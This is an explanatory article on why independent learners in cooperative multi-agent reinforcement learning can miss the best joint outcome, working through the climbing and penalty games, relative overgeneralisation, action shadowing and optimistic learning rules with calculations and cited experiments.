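# Why independent learners in cooperative games can miss the best joint outcome, and what hidden values have to do with it

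## What an independent learner sees, and what it is meant to find

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. An agent is any program or machine that chooses actions, such as one robot in a team that carries a load or the controller of one set of traffic lights. It acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its later choices, without being told which action is right. For a single agent in a simple setting, there are proofs that this process ends in the best behaviour. Those proofs no longer hold when several agents learn at the same time, each on its own. Such a team can settle on a joint behaviour that is worse than the best one available but that no member can improve alone.

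Independent learners might miss the best joint outcome because they see too little of one another. To judge whether this is the reason, we need to specify what each agent sees, what it computes from that, and what the team is supposed to find.

### The game and its best outcome

In the simplest cooperative game, the agents face the same situation every round. Each agent picks an action from its own list without seeing what the others pick, and then all of them receive the same reward. A joint action consists of one action from each agent. Because chance may affect the reward, the joint value table lists the average reward for each joint action, called its expected reward.

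Here is such a table for two agents, A and B, with two actions each:

| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays 0 | 0 | −5 |
| A plays 1 | −5 | 10 |

The joint optimum is for both agents to play 1, which gives a reward of 10. If both are playing 0 and either agent alone switches to 1, the reward falls from 0 to −5. Neither can gain by switching alone, so both playing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. (A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and the rule may be random.) Both playing 1 is also a Nash equilibrium, since the reward drops by 15 if one agent switches to 0. The table therefore has a good equilibrium and a suboptimal one, although the agents have no conflict of interest and both prefer the reward of 10.

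The example comes from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. The original uses letters instead of numbers, and it completes a short proof about how joint optima relate to equilibria. In a common-payoff game, the joint optimum is always an equilibrium. If it were not, some agent could raise its own reward by changing only its part of the joint policy. Since all agents share the same reward, that change would give the team a higher reward than the optimum does, which is impossible. But an equilibrium need not be a joint optimum, as the table shows, and it can fall short by any amount. If the 10 were replaced with 1,000, both agents playing 0 would still be an equilibrium.

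The proof depends on the shared reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has a separate reward, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but a player who defects alone gets 5. So mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, even though it is better for both than mutual defection. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) draws the same contrast. The difficulty for a cooperative team is reaching its optimum, which it then has no reason to leave.

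### Learning a value from rewards

An agent that knew the joint value table could simply look up the best cell. A learning agent does not know it and has to estimate from experience. The usual method is Q-learning. In a game with one state the agent keeps one number, Q(a), for each action a, as its estimate of the reward that a will bring. After playing a and receiving the reward r, it updates that number:

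Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. With α = 0.1 and an estimate of 0, a reward of 10 moves the estimate to 1. A second reward of 10 moves it to 1.9, and a reward of 0 then moves it back to 1.71. A constant rate gives recent rewards more weight than old ones. If instead α is 1 on the first try of an action, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, Q(a) is the plain average of all the rewards from a so far. A single agent's estimates converge to the true expected rewards if its learning rate falls suitably slowly, as this one does, and it keeps trying every action. In games with several states, the agent keeps a value for each action in each state, and the update also includes the reward expected from the next state onwards.

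The agent has to act while it learns. If it always played the action that currently looks best, a few unlucky early rewards could put it off a good action for ever, so it needs some exploration, that is, it must sometimes try actions that do not look best. Two rules are common. Under the epsilon-greedy rule the agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise plays the one with the highest estimate. Boltzmann exploration, also known as softmax, grades the choice by the estimates themselves:

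P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all the agent's actions b, and τ is a temperature. If two actions have estimates 5 and 4, the agent plays the first about 52% of the time at τ = 10, about 73% at τ = 1, and nearly always at τ = 0.1. Designers usually lower ε or τ as learning goes on, so that the agent explores widely at first and later acts on what it has learned.

In a team of n agents that each explore with probability ε, at least one agent explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which Matignon and colleagues call the global exploration. For seven agents that each explore 10% of the time, this probability is 52%, so more than half of the team's rewards reflect at least one agent's random choice.

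### Two kinds of learner

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) names two ways to use Q-learning in a team. An independent learner applies the update to its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. It records only what it did and what it received in each round. After each round, a joint-action learner also sees what the others did, and it learns a value for every joint action. For the game in the table above, an independent learner keeps two values and a joint-action learner keeps four.

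A joint-action learner controls only its own half of the joint action, so the four numbers alone are not enough for it to choose an action. It also counts how often its partner has played each action, uses those frequencies to predict what the partner will do, and calculates the expected payoff of each of its own actions.

A joint-action learner has strictly more information than an independent learner, but it needs a much larger value table. Matignon and colleagues give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners need 7 × 6 = 42 values per state for the whole team. The joint table has 6^7 = 279,936 entries per state, and every joint-action learner that keeps its own copy has to store and fill all of them. Observing the other agents is also hard in practice. A robot has to infer what its teammate is doing from noisy sensors, and the survey lists this among the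 main reasons to prefer independent learners in robotics.

Sometimes an agent cannot find out what the others are doing. Li, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits*, have in mind AI systems assembled from separate modules, in which one controller adapts the prompts, another the document retrieval and another the use of tools, all based on a single score for the final output. Black-box interfaces or separate ownership may hide what the other controllers do, and even that they exist. Independent learning is still possible because it needs only the agent's own action and the shared reward.

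### What the independent learner's estimate means

Suppose for now that the other agents have stopped learning and play fixed, possibly random, policies. Agent i's estimate for its action a_i stops drifting when the rewards above it and the rewards below it balance out, so that the average of r − Q_i(a_i) is zero. The estimate then equals the average reward over all the rounds in which agent i played a_i. Those rounds differ in what the others were doing. Sort them by the others' actions, written a_−i, weight each group by how often it occurs, and the average becomes

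Q_i(a_i) = Σ P(a_−i) · Q(a_i, a_−i)

where the sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions and Q(a_i, a_−i) is the entry in the joint value table. This is the local value of a_i. The agent never carries out the sum and could not, since it knows neither the probabilities nor the entries. It only averages its rewards, and the partners' behaviour supplies the weights. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derives the corresponding formula for agents that act over many steps on partial information. There the weights also cover what the other agents have seen and done so far.

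In the game above, let q be the probability that B plays 1. A's local value for action 0 is −5q, and for action 1 it is 15q − 5. Action 1 looks better to A only when q is above 1/4. Whether A prefers its half of the joint optimum therefore depends on how often B plays 1, and A's estimate weights the payoff of 10 by q.

Two further games show how much information averaging loses. In the matching game, the agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In the flat game, they earn 5 whatever they do.

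| Game | Own action | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Local value, random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Matching | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Flat | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flat | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Against a partner that picks uniformly at random, every action in both games has a local value of 5, but the optimum is 10 in one game and 5 in the other. The same problem arises whenever the reward is 5 + d for matching and 5 − d for failing to match. Every local value is 5 whatever d is, while the best joint action has a reward of 5 + |d|, so the local values don't reveal the optimum.

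The agent does see some sign of the matching game's optimum, because it receives a mixture of tens and zeros in that game and only fives in the other. The update rule then averages this difference away. Claus and Boutilier note that an independent learner could favour actions whose rewards vary a lot, as a sign that another agent is involved, but they think this runs against the spirit of independent learning. It would not always help either. If a game paid 10 or 0 on a coin toss, regardless of what anyone did, its rewards would look exactly like those of the matching game with a random partner, and the agent could not tell the two games apart from its own record.

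Claus and Boutilier ran the matching game with both kinds of learner. If the agents explore uniformly at random forever, their estimates of both actions settle at 5. Chance will leave each agent with a slight preference, but the two preferences may not agree. With Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, the independent learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two good outcomes in about half the trials. They coordinated because each agent's preference reinforced the other's. For example, if B happens to play 0 in 60% of rounds, A's local values become 6 for action 0 and 4 for the other action, so A plays 0 more often, which raises B's estimate of 0.

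Averaged over 100 trials, the joint-action learners did only somewhat better at any given point. They knew the value of every joint action, but they then averaged those values over their forecast of the partner's choices, which gave roughly the number that the independent learner had learned directly. This suggests that the failure is not simply a matter of missing information. The matching game is also forgiving, with two equally good answers and no payoff below zero. In harsher games, the same averaging leads both kinds of learner away from the best joint action.

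### Four things that can be hidden

Agents can be "hidden" from one another in at least four senses, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

Unlike a joint-action learner, an independent learner does not see its partner's actions. In the matching game, an agent that does see them can fill in all four cells of the payoff table and discover that 10 is available.

An agent may also be ignorant of its partner's value estimates, the Q-values the partner uses to choose its actions. Seeing these estimates is different from seeing the partner's actions. While both agents still play at random, each agent's estimates are 5 and 5 in both the matching game and the flat game, so A couldn't tell which game it was in even if it saw all of B's estimates. One agent's local values are the table's row averages and the other's are its column averages, and many different tables share the same averages.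 The estimates do help an agent predict what its partner will do. A partner whose estimates are 6 and 4 will probably play its first action, and an agent that knows this can respond without waiting for its own averages to catch up.

In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so each agent already knows its partner's. In many real networks, agents receive different rewards, which can be hidden from one another. *Distributed Value Functions* (Schneider, Wong and colleagues, 1999) considers power grids, network switches and traffic, in which each node senses, acts and collects reward only locally while the goal concerns the whole system. An agent in such a network can harm a neighboring node without ever receiving a signal of it.

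A partner's observations begin to matter once the world has more than one state and no agent sees all of it. For example, a robot that does not know its teammate has found the corridor blocked can mistake a sensible detour for an error. The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which team members share one reward and act over time, each on its own partial view.

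Experiments do not always separate these four things. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent agents with agents that shared their sensations, episodes or learned policies. Another agent's sensations helped when the learner could use them efficiently. Sharing policies or episodes sped up learning but required more communication. On tasks that needed joint work, partners could clearly outperform independent agents, although they sometimes learned slowly at first. An episode records what an agent sensed, did and received, so sharing one reveals three of the four things at once, and a gain from sharing it does not show which of them was missing.

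At the other extreme, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, allow no communication, so each player uses only its own actions, observations and rewards. They study a class of games in which a player's actions can affect other players' rewards but not their states. This class includes games with one common reward. Under some further conditions, they prove that the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players can therefore find an equilibrium with all four things hidden, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is the best one.

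### Partners that learn as well

The formula for the local value assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán shows that if they do, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving it gives the best response to those policies. When the whole team is learning, the assumption is false from the first round, because every agent is changing its policy in response to its own rewards.

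In the first game, suppose B at first plays 1 in only 10% of rounds. A's local values are then −0.5 for action 0 and −3.5 for action 1, so A has good reason to prefer 0. If B later comes to play 1 half the time, the values become −2.5 and 2.5, and their order reverses. To A, the rules of the game seem to have changed, even though the joint value table is the same. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it arises because each agent is trying to estimate quantities that change as the other agents learn.

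Learning is harder when the partner's policy keeps changing. A falling learning rate, which guarantees convergence for a single agent, now locks in an average over policies the partner no longer follows. With a constant rate, the learner's estimates track the current policy more closely but never settle, and every exploratory move shifts them. Stored experience also goes out of date as the partner changes. And when an action that used to earn a high reward suddenly earns a low one, an independent learner cannot tell whether its partner has adopted a new policy, was exploring for one round, or played no part because the reward is random.

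Researchers have only partly settled how much of the single-agent theory still holds when several agents learn at once. For repeated games with one state, Claus and Boutilier argue informally that, under certain conditions, both kinds of learner end up at an equilibrium with a probability that approaches one. The main conditions are that exploration fades and that each agent still tries every action infinitely often. For the general case, with many states and agents that see only part of the state, Amato still describes it as an open question which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge, and what it converges to.

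Non-stationarity and convergence to the wrong equilibrium are different problems, though they are easily confused. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), lists them as separate challenges, and the first game shows why. If both agents settle on action 0 and their exploration dies away, each agent's environment becomes stationary. A then correctly estimates the value of action 0 as 0 and the value of action 1 as −5, but the team still receives a reward of 0 when it could receive 10.

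## The climbing game: how averaging over a partner hides the best joint action

In the matching game, each agent's slight preference reinforced its partner's, and the pair soon settled on one of two equally good outcomes. Claus and Boutilier also devised a harsher game, the climbing game, in which learning of the same kind leads the pair away from the best outcome. Each agent has three actions, and both agents receive the reward in the cell that they jointly select:

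| | Column player: a | Column player: b | Column player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row player: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row player: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The joint optimum is (a, a), with a reward of 11. (b, b) gives 7 and is also an equilibrium, since either agent switching alone would lower the reward to 6, 0 or −30. But (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because the row player can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b. Each joint action always gives the same reward, so the only randomness comes from the agents' choices.

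Researchers still use the game as a test. *QSIM* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, includes a version with the actions reordered and notes that many algorithms get stuck at safer equilibria.

### What random play teaches each agent

At the start neither agent has a reason to prefer any action, so suppose that both choose uniformly at random. The row player's local value for a is then (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33. The other local values follow in the same way:

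| Own action | Row player's local value | Column player's local value |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| b | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| c | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents rank c first, although no joint action that includes c pays more than 6. They do receive the reward of 11, in about one round in nine. But each agent receives −30 from action a just as often, and its estimate for a averages these rewards together, while c never pays less than 0. More random play would only make the estimates more accurate and c more certain to rank first.

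Action a looks best only if the partner plays it much more often than the 33% of rounds expected from random play. If the column player splits its remaining play evenly between b and c, the row player prefers a only when the column player chooses a in more than 61% of rounds. With the roles reversed, the column player prefers a only when the row player chooses it in more than 65% of rounds.

### The climb to (b, b)

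Claus and Boutilier ran two learners for about 2,500 rounds of this game. The learners used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature that started at 10,000 and fell slowly. At the starting temperature, a gap of eight points between two estimates changes the odds of choosing one action over the other by less than 0.1%, so early play was almost uniformly random.

As the temperature fell, the agents settled on (c, c), for a reward of 5. The row player then found that b yields 6 against a partner that mostly plays c, and moved to b. The column player then switched to b as well, which raised the reward from 6 to 7. The pair stayed at (b, b).

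Every move along this path was a correct response to the partner's current behaviour and raised the team's reward. Improving further, from 7 to 11, requires both agents to switch to a in the same round, because an agent that tries a alone gets −30.

The agents may also need to explore less before they start to climb. Suppose they are epsilon-greedy and have settled on (c, c). If the row player switches to b, it gets −30 whenever its partner explores a. Its local values are 6 − 35ε/3 for b and 5 − 10ε/3 for c, so b looks better only when the partner's exploration rate ε is below 0.12. Once the row player has moved to b, the column player follows only if the row player's exploration rate is below 3/37, or about 0.08. Claus and Boutilier make the more general point that simultaneous exploration may have to become rare before the next step along the path is worth taking.

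### A theorem about equilibria

Claus and Boutilier's convergence result covers this behaviour. In full, it has four conditions:

- The learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualifies.
- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- In every round, each action has a non-zero probability of being chosen.
- The probability that an agent plays an action other than its current favourite goes to zero.

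Let E_t be the probability that the agents play a deterministic equilibrium (one in which each agent has a single fixed action) in round t. For any positive η and δ, there is a round T after which E_t is within η of 1 with probability greater than 1 − δ.

The supporting argument has two parts. If the agents are at an equilibrium, only many exploratory moves close together can move them away from it, and this becomes less and less likely over time. If they are not at an equilibrium, at least one agent has a better reply to its partner's current action. That agent will eventually try the better reply often enough, while its partner's action stays the same, to learn that it is better and switch. In a common-payoff game, each such switch raises the shared reward, so the agents cannot cycle, and because there are finitely many joint actions, the switching must eventually stop.

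Each step of the argument compares one agent's actions while the partner's behavior is held fixed. It never compares one equilibrium with another, so (b, b) satisfies the theorem as well as (a, a) does. Claus and Boutilier acknowledged that their learners may miss the optimal equilibrium and thought little could be done about it for independent learners, but later researchers found learning rules that solve the climbing game from an agent's own rewards.

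Even the guarantee of reaching some equilibrium may not help much in a larger game. Agents stay at an equilibrium because they explore less over time, but exploring less also slows their progress towards one. If they first settle on a joint action many switches away from an equilibrium, each switch takes longer than the last. The learning rate also falls over time, so they need more experience to correct an old estimate.

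### How often plain Q-learning succeeds

Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of independent Q-learning on the climbing game. In 16% of them, the agents' preferred actions at the end of the trial formed the best joint action. The researchers had tuned the exploration by trial and error to get the best result they could.

A larger test gave almost the same figure. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, ran plain Q-learning 10,000 times, with 15,000 rounds per run, and it found the optimum in 1,661 runs. They too tuned the settings for each game, and the best exploration rate they found for plain Q-learning in this game was zero.

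When the agents don't explore, a short calculation explains the result. Assume that all estimates start at 0 and agents break ties at random. A reward of 0 changes nothing, so the agents keep choosing at random until they reach one of the six cells with a non-zero reward. If that cell is (a, a), both estimates for a become positive and the agents play a from then on. If it is another cell with a positive reward, they keep playing that one. If it is one of the cells with −30, one of the agents never plays a again. The agents therefore end at the optimum with probability 1/6, or in about 1,667 runs out of 10,000.

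So the best setting Wei and Luke found for plain Q-learning succeeded no more often than a lucky first draw would. Matignon and colleagues' 16% is also close to 1/6, but they tuned their learners separately, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Reaching (a, a) and staying there

It would be natural to suppose that (a, a) is too fragile to last, with a loss of 41 points waiting whenever an agent's partner strays to b. In fact it tolerates a great deal of exploration. Suppose that both agents are epsilon-greedy and currently favour a. Each plays a with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the other two actions with probability ε/3. The local value of a is then the same for both agents:

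11(1 − 2ε/3) − 30(ε/3) + 0(ε/3) = 11 − 52ε/3

The next-best action is c, with a local value of 5ε/3 for the row player and 11ε/3 for the column player. The row player therefore prefers a as long as ε is below 11/19, or about 0.58, and the column player does as long as ε is below 11/21, or about 0.52. So a is still the best reply for each player even if both act at random in half of all rounds.

These figures are averages, so a run of bad luck could still push a learner's estimate of a below its estimate of c, especially if its learning rate is high. But the main obstacle is reaching (a, a). If the agents are at (b, b) and each explores in 3% of rounds, they both play a in the same round once in 10,000 rounds on average. When one agent does try a, its partner is nearly always playing b, and the −30 payoff keeps its estimate of a low.

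### Relative overgeneralisation

The standard name for this kind of failure, relative overgeneralisation, comes from evolutionary computation. In cooperative coevolution, a program evolves the parts of a solution in separate populations and scores each candidate part by how well it works with candidates from the other populations. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, concluded that such programs are not, in general, suited to finding the best combination of parts. One reason is relative overgeneralisation, in which the populations move towards regions where many candidates do well with whatever partners they currently have. For a single learner, this means preferring an action that does tolerably with many partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action.

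Wiegand's model shows why independent learners face the same problem. Each candidate meets every member of the other population, and its score is the average payoff. This score is the local value, with population shares in place of the partner's action probabilities. A candidate's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by the ratio of its score to its own population's average.

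Adding 31 to every payoff makes the scores positive, so the climbing game fits this model. If all three actions start with equal shares, the share of a falls from 33.3% to 29.8% in both populations after one generation, while the share of c rises to 39.5% in the row population and 41.9% in the column population. Over further generations, a nearly disappears, and the populations then make the same climb to (b, b).

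The model has infinite populations and no random error. Wiegand concludes that these programs can settle on an inferior combination even with perfect information about the average scores. According to *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, the fittest candidates tend to be "jacks-of-all-trades".

Independent learners can also go wrong because they have too little data, which is a separate problem. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, give an example with separate rewards in which both agents still prefer the same outcome. If both play A, each gets 12, and if both play B, each gets 2. If they differ, the one playing A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so the averages favour the right action. But in a sample of four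 rounds, the agents might differ every time. Each would then get 0 from A and 6 from B, and would shift towards B. A larger or better balanced sample corrects this error, but in the climbing game even a perfectly balanced sample gives the misleading averages in the table above.

Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, applied the idea to reinforcement learners as well as to coevolution. In one of their games, each agent chooses among 1,024 positions, and the rewards form two hills. One peaks at 1,050 and the other at 950, but the higher hill is about 19 times as steep. An agent that averages its rewards over random partner choices can no longer tell which hill is higher. Once the partner's choices cluster around the lower peak, the agent's rewards no longer show that the higher one exists.

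Panait and colleagues tested coevolution on these hills, with 250 runs for each method. When they scored each action by pairing it with a single partner action, the final team reward averaged 960, close to the lower peak. When they paired each action with ten partner actions in the same game and kept only the best result, the final team reward averaged 1,042.

Wei and Luke hold that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent. Algebra confirms this for two agents when each treats its partner as uniformly random. Let the two equilibria of a two-action game have payoffs H and L, with H larger, and let the other two cells have payoffs x and y. Random play misleads the row player if H + x < L + y, and the column player if H + y < L + x. Adding these gives 2H < 2L, which is false, so random play cannot mislead both agents at once. With three agents, two actions are enough.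 Suppose the team receives 10 if all three play 1, −30 if exactly two do, 0 if one does and 5 if none does. Against random partners, action 1 averages −12.5 and action 0 averages −6.25, so all three agents prefer 0.

### Action shadowing and shadowed equilibria

*Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (Fulda and Ventura, 2007) defines a term for this problem, action shadowing. An agent's action shadows a joint action if it is the agent's best response to its partners' current behaviour, yet every joint action that includes it has a lower payoff than the shadowed one. The shadowing is maximal if the shadowed joint action is the best in the game. In the climbing game, c maximally shadows (a, a) for both agents when they play randomly, and b maximally shadows it once they have settled on (b, b).

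Fulda and Ventura trace this to a mismatch in Q-learning, where the reward depends on the joint action but each agent credits it to its own action alone. They prove that a cooperative team will play optimally if each agent learns a best response to the others, there is no maximal action shadowing, and there is only one optimum. In the climbing game, the agents learn best responses and there is only one optimum, so shadowing must be the cause of the failure.

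Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium "shadowed" by another joint policy if the worst result of a single agent leaving the equilibrium is lower than the worst result of a single agent leaving the other policy. If one agent leaves (a, a) or (b, b), the reward can fall to −30, but if one agent leaves (c, c), it can never fall below 0. So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

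Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralisation as a special case of action shadowing, and the climbing game shows the difference. Action shadowing explains both why the agents first choose c and why they later stay at (b, b). Averaging over many partner actions explains only the first choice, because at (b, b) each agent's partner nearly always plays b.

A game of Wei and Luke's separates averaging from penalties:

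| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a random partner, a averages 3.33, b averages 3.67 and c averages 4.33, so both agents are drawn to (c, c), which yields 7 instead of the 10 from (a, a). Yet (c, c) does not shadow (a, a) in Matignon and colleagues' sense, because the worst result of leaving either joint action is 0. Averaging can therefore mislead agents even without large penalties, though such penalties make the climbing game harder.

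### Would seeing the partner's values help?

Suppose the two agents shared their local values after a period of random play. The row player would learn that its partner also ranks c first, and by a wider margin, and both agents would become more confident in the wrong action.

A cleverer use of the six numbers would not rescue them either. As with the matching and flat games, a different table has the same averages:

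| | Column player: a | Column player: b | Column player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: a | −9 | −10 | 0 |
| Row player: b | −9 | −10 | 2 |
| Row player: c | −1 | −3 | 9 |

The row averages are again −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, and the column averages −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. In this game, (c, c) is the joint optimum, so agents that follow their averages are right to choose it.

Exchanging estimates after the agents have settled on (b, b) would be no more useful. With little exploration left, both estimate a at close to −30, so each would find that its partner agrees about a. In principle, an agent could record how its own averages shift as its partner's estimates change, and work back to the individual cells. But it would then be using the partner's estimates to infer how often the partner had played each action.

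An agent that saw its partner's actions directly would learn that a pays 11 when both agents play it, and Fulda and Ventura recommend such observation as a way to prevent shadowing. It isn't enough if a joint-action learner then averages over its forecast of the partner's play. It also isn't necessary here, because the payoffs are fixed and each agent has already received the 11 during random play. The highest reward the row player has seen is 11 from a, 7 from b and 5 from c, while the column player has seen 11, 7 and 6. If the agents ranked actions by their highest reward instead of their average, both would rank a first without any information from the partner.

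## The penalty game: two equally good answers and one safe one

The climbing game has one best joint action. Claus and Boutilier also devised a game with two, in which a pair that mixes them up pays a penalty k. The penalty is zero or negative:

| | Column player: a | Column player: b | Column player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row player: b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row player: c | k | 0 | 10 |

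Both (a, a) and (c, c) are joint optima. The reward for (b, b) is only 2, but it is also an equilibrium, because if just one agent switches to another action, the reward drops to 0. Action b is the safe choice because an agent that plays it never risks the penalty.

The agents face two difficulties. First, they must settle on the same optimum, because they receive k if one plays a and the other plays c. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem and use the term only for incompatible optima. If k were 10, any combination of a and c would yield 10, so the agents would not need to agree on one. Second, the agents must keep trying a and c long enough to reach agreement, even though the penalties they receive along the way make b look better. Matignon and colleagues say that (b, b) shadows both optima whenever k is negative.

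Setting k to 0 removes the penalty, so the agents only have to settle on the same one of the two optima. Independent Q-learners then reached an optimum in all of Matignon and colleagues' 500 trials. With k = −100 and carefully tuned exploration, they still did so in 97% of trials, compared with 16% in the climbing game, where the worst payoff is only −30. The size of the penalty alone therefore cannot explain why independent learners miss the optimum.

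### How large a penalty it takes

Against a partner that plays at random, a and c each have a local value of (10 + k)/3, and b has a local value of 2/3. Once k is below −8, b looks best. With k = −100, the value of a and c is −30, while b's is still 2/3.

The penalty also limits how much exploration an optimum can withstand. Suppose that k = −100 and that both agents are epsilon-greedy and currently favour a. Each plays b in a share ε/3 of rounds and c in another ε/3. The local values are then

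a: 10(1 − 2ε/3) − 100(ε/3) = 10 − 40ε

b: 2(ε/3) = 0.67ε

Action a has the higher expected payoff only while ε is below about 0.25. Above that rate, two agents that have already found an optimum learn to leave it. For other penalties k, the limit is 30/(22 − k), which is 0.94 when k = −10.

The safe equilibrium has no such limit when k is −100. If both agents favour b, the local value of b is 2 − 4ε/3, which is never less than 0.67, while the value of a and c is −30ε, so no amount of exploration makes switching look worthwhile. With k = 0, exploration above 43% makes a and c better than b, so the agents' own exploration leads them away from the safe equilibrium.

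### What joint-action learners gain from seeing their partner

Claus and Boutilier ran joint-action learners on this game with penalties from 0 to −100, averaging over 100 trials and using two cooling speeds for the temperature. The chance of reaching an optimum fell as the penalty grew. When k was near 0, a lucky run of early rewards sometimes gave a or c a high estimate, and the pair then converged on an optimum. With a penalty such as −100, they considered convergence to (b, b) virtually certain. They report the same general pattern for independent learners.

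These joint-action learners could learn all nine cells of the table, including the two payoffs of 10, but as in the matching game, they averaged those values over their beliefs about the partner. After random play, they give each of the partner's actions a probability of one third, so with k = −100 the averages are again −30, 0.67 and −30.

Beliefs are also slow to change. Suppose A has watched B play at random for 100 rounds, and B then plays only a. If A counts every past round equally, B has to play a for 307 rounds in a row before a becomes A's best reply. If A counts only the last 100 rounds, 76 rounds are enough. Claus and Boutilier mention that limited histories of this kind showed considerable practical value in their initial experiments, though they give no results.

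Two joint-action learners at (b, b) both know that they could be earning 10. One of them could deliberately play a until its partner's beliefs changed enough for it to play a too. This would lose fairly little reward, because a against b yields 0 rather than k. After 1,000 rounds at (b, b), B would have to play a for 201 rounds before A followed. The pair would lose 402 in reward and recover it within 51 rounds at the optimum. Only an agent that cares little about future rewards should refuse. But neither learner plans ahead in this way. Apart from random exploration, each plays its best reply. Claus and Boutilier note that planning such a move can become intractable in more complex settings, and they turn to simpler rules.

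### Three optimistic rules

Their three remedies all keep Boltzmann exploration but change how it scores each action. Let M be the highest joint value an agent could get by playing a given action, which is 10 for a and c and 2 for b. The table shows the scores for k = −10 when the agent believes its partner is equally likely to play each action.

| Rule | Score of an action | a or c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
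| Normal | Expected value under the agent's beliefs | 0 | 0.67 |
| Optimistic | M | 10 | 2 |
| Weighted optimistic | M times the believed chance of the matching action | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Combined | Half M, half the expected value | 5 | 1.33 |

With the optimistic rule, the agents are no longer drawn to b, but they can't choose between a and c. Both actions score 10 whatever the partner does, so each agent picks between them at random, and the two choose different actions half the time. At k = −10, their average reward is about 0, which is worse than the 2 they would get at (b, b). At k = −100, it would be −45. Claus and Boutilier found that the rule did poorly in this game but reasonably well in simpler ones.

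Weighting by beliefs fixes this because the penalty drops out of the scores. As soon as A expects B to play a more often than c, A scores a above c and plays it more. B then comes to expect a more often too. In the experiment, this rule led to an optimum every time. The combined rule did too, and it earned more reward before reaching the optimum, presumably because half of its score still counts the penalties.

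Claus and Boutilier describe these experiments as preliminary, and they tested only k = −10. The combined rule would need retuning for larger penalties. With equal weights, it ranks b first against a random partner once k falls below −32. To avoid this at k = −100, the optimistic part would need a weight of about 0.8.

An independent learner can find M from its own highest rewards, as in the climbing game, but it cannot compute the weights, because they depend on how often the partner plays each action. So in this game, observing the partner's actions helps an agent choose between the two optima, provided that it does not use its observations to average in the penalty.

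### How fast the agents stop exploring

Plain independent Q-learners can often get even that choice right, but their success depends heavily on the exploration schedule. Matignon and colleagues varied the schedule with k = −100, running 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds for each one. The agents used softmax exploration and multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor after every round, which determines the values in the third column.

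| Starting temperature | Factor per round | Rounds spent cooling from 50 to 10 | Trials that reached an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 15 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 160 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 321 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 536 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | Still above 12 at the end | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 321 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 321 | 84.8% |

A calculation with expected values suggests why slow cooling helps. If B plays a more often than c by some margin d, A's local value for a exceeds its local value for c by 110d. A then favours a, which makes a more attractive to B. At high temperatures this preference hardly affects either agent's choices and dies away. It begins to grow at a temperature of about 25, when each agent still plays a in roughly 23% of rounds and c in another 23%. The pair gradually drops one of the two actions, which ends the penalty for one agent playing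 a while the other plays c, and the remaining action earns 10 whenever both play it.

This feedback also coordinated the agents in the matching game, but it takes time to work. With a factor of 0.9, the temperature passes through the important range in a few rounds, before the estimates can adjust, and the agents get stuck on b. The starting temperature hardly matters, as the three results for 0.995 show. The slowest schedule probably did worse because the trials ended before the agents had settled. In the climbing game, a and b compete under the same feedback, and the row player already favours b because it yields 6 when the partner plays c.

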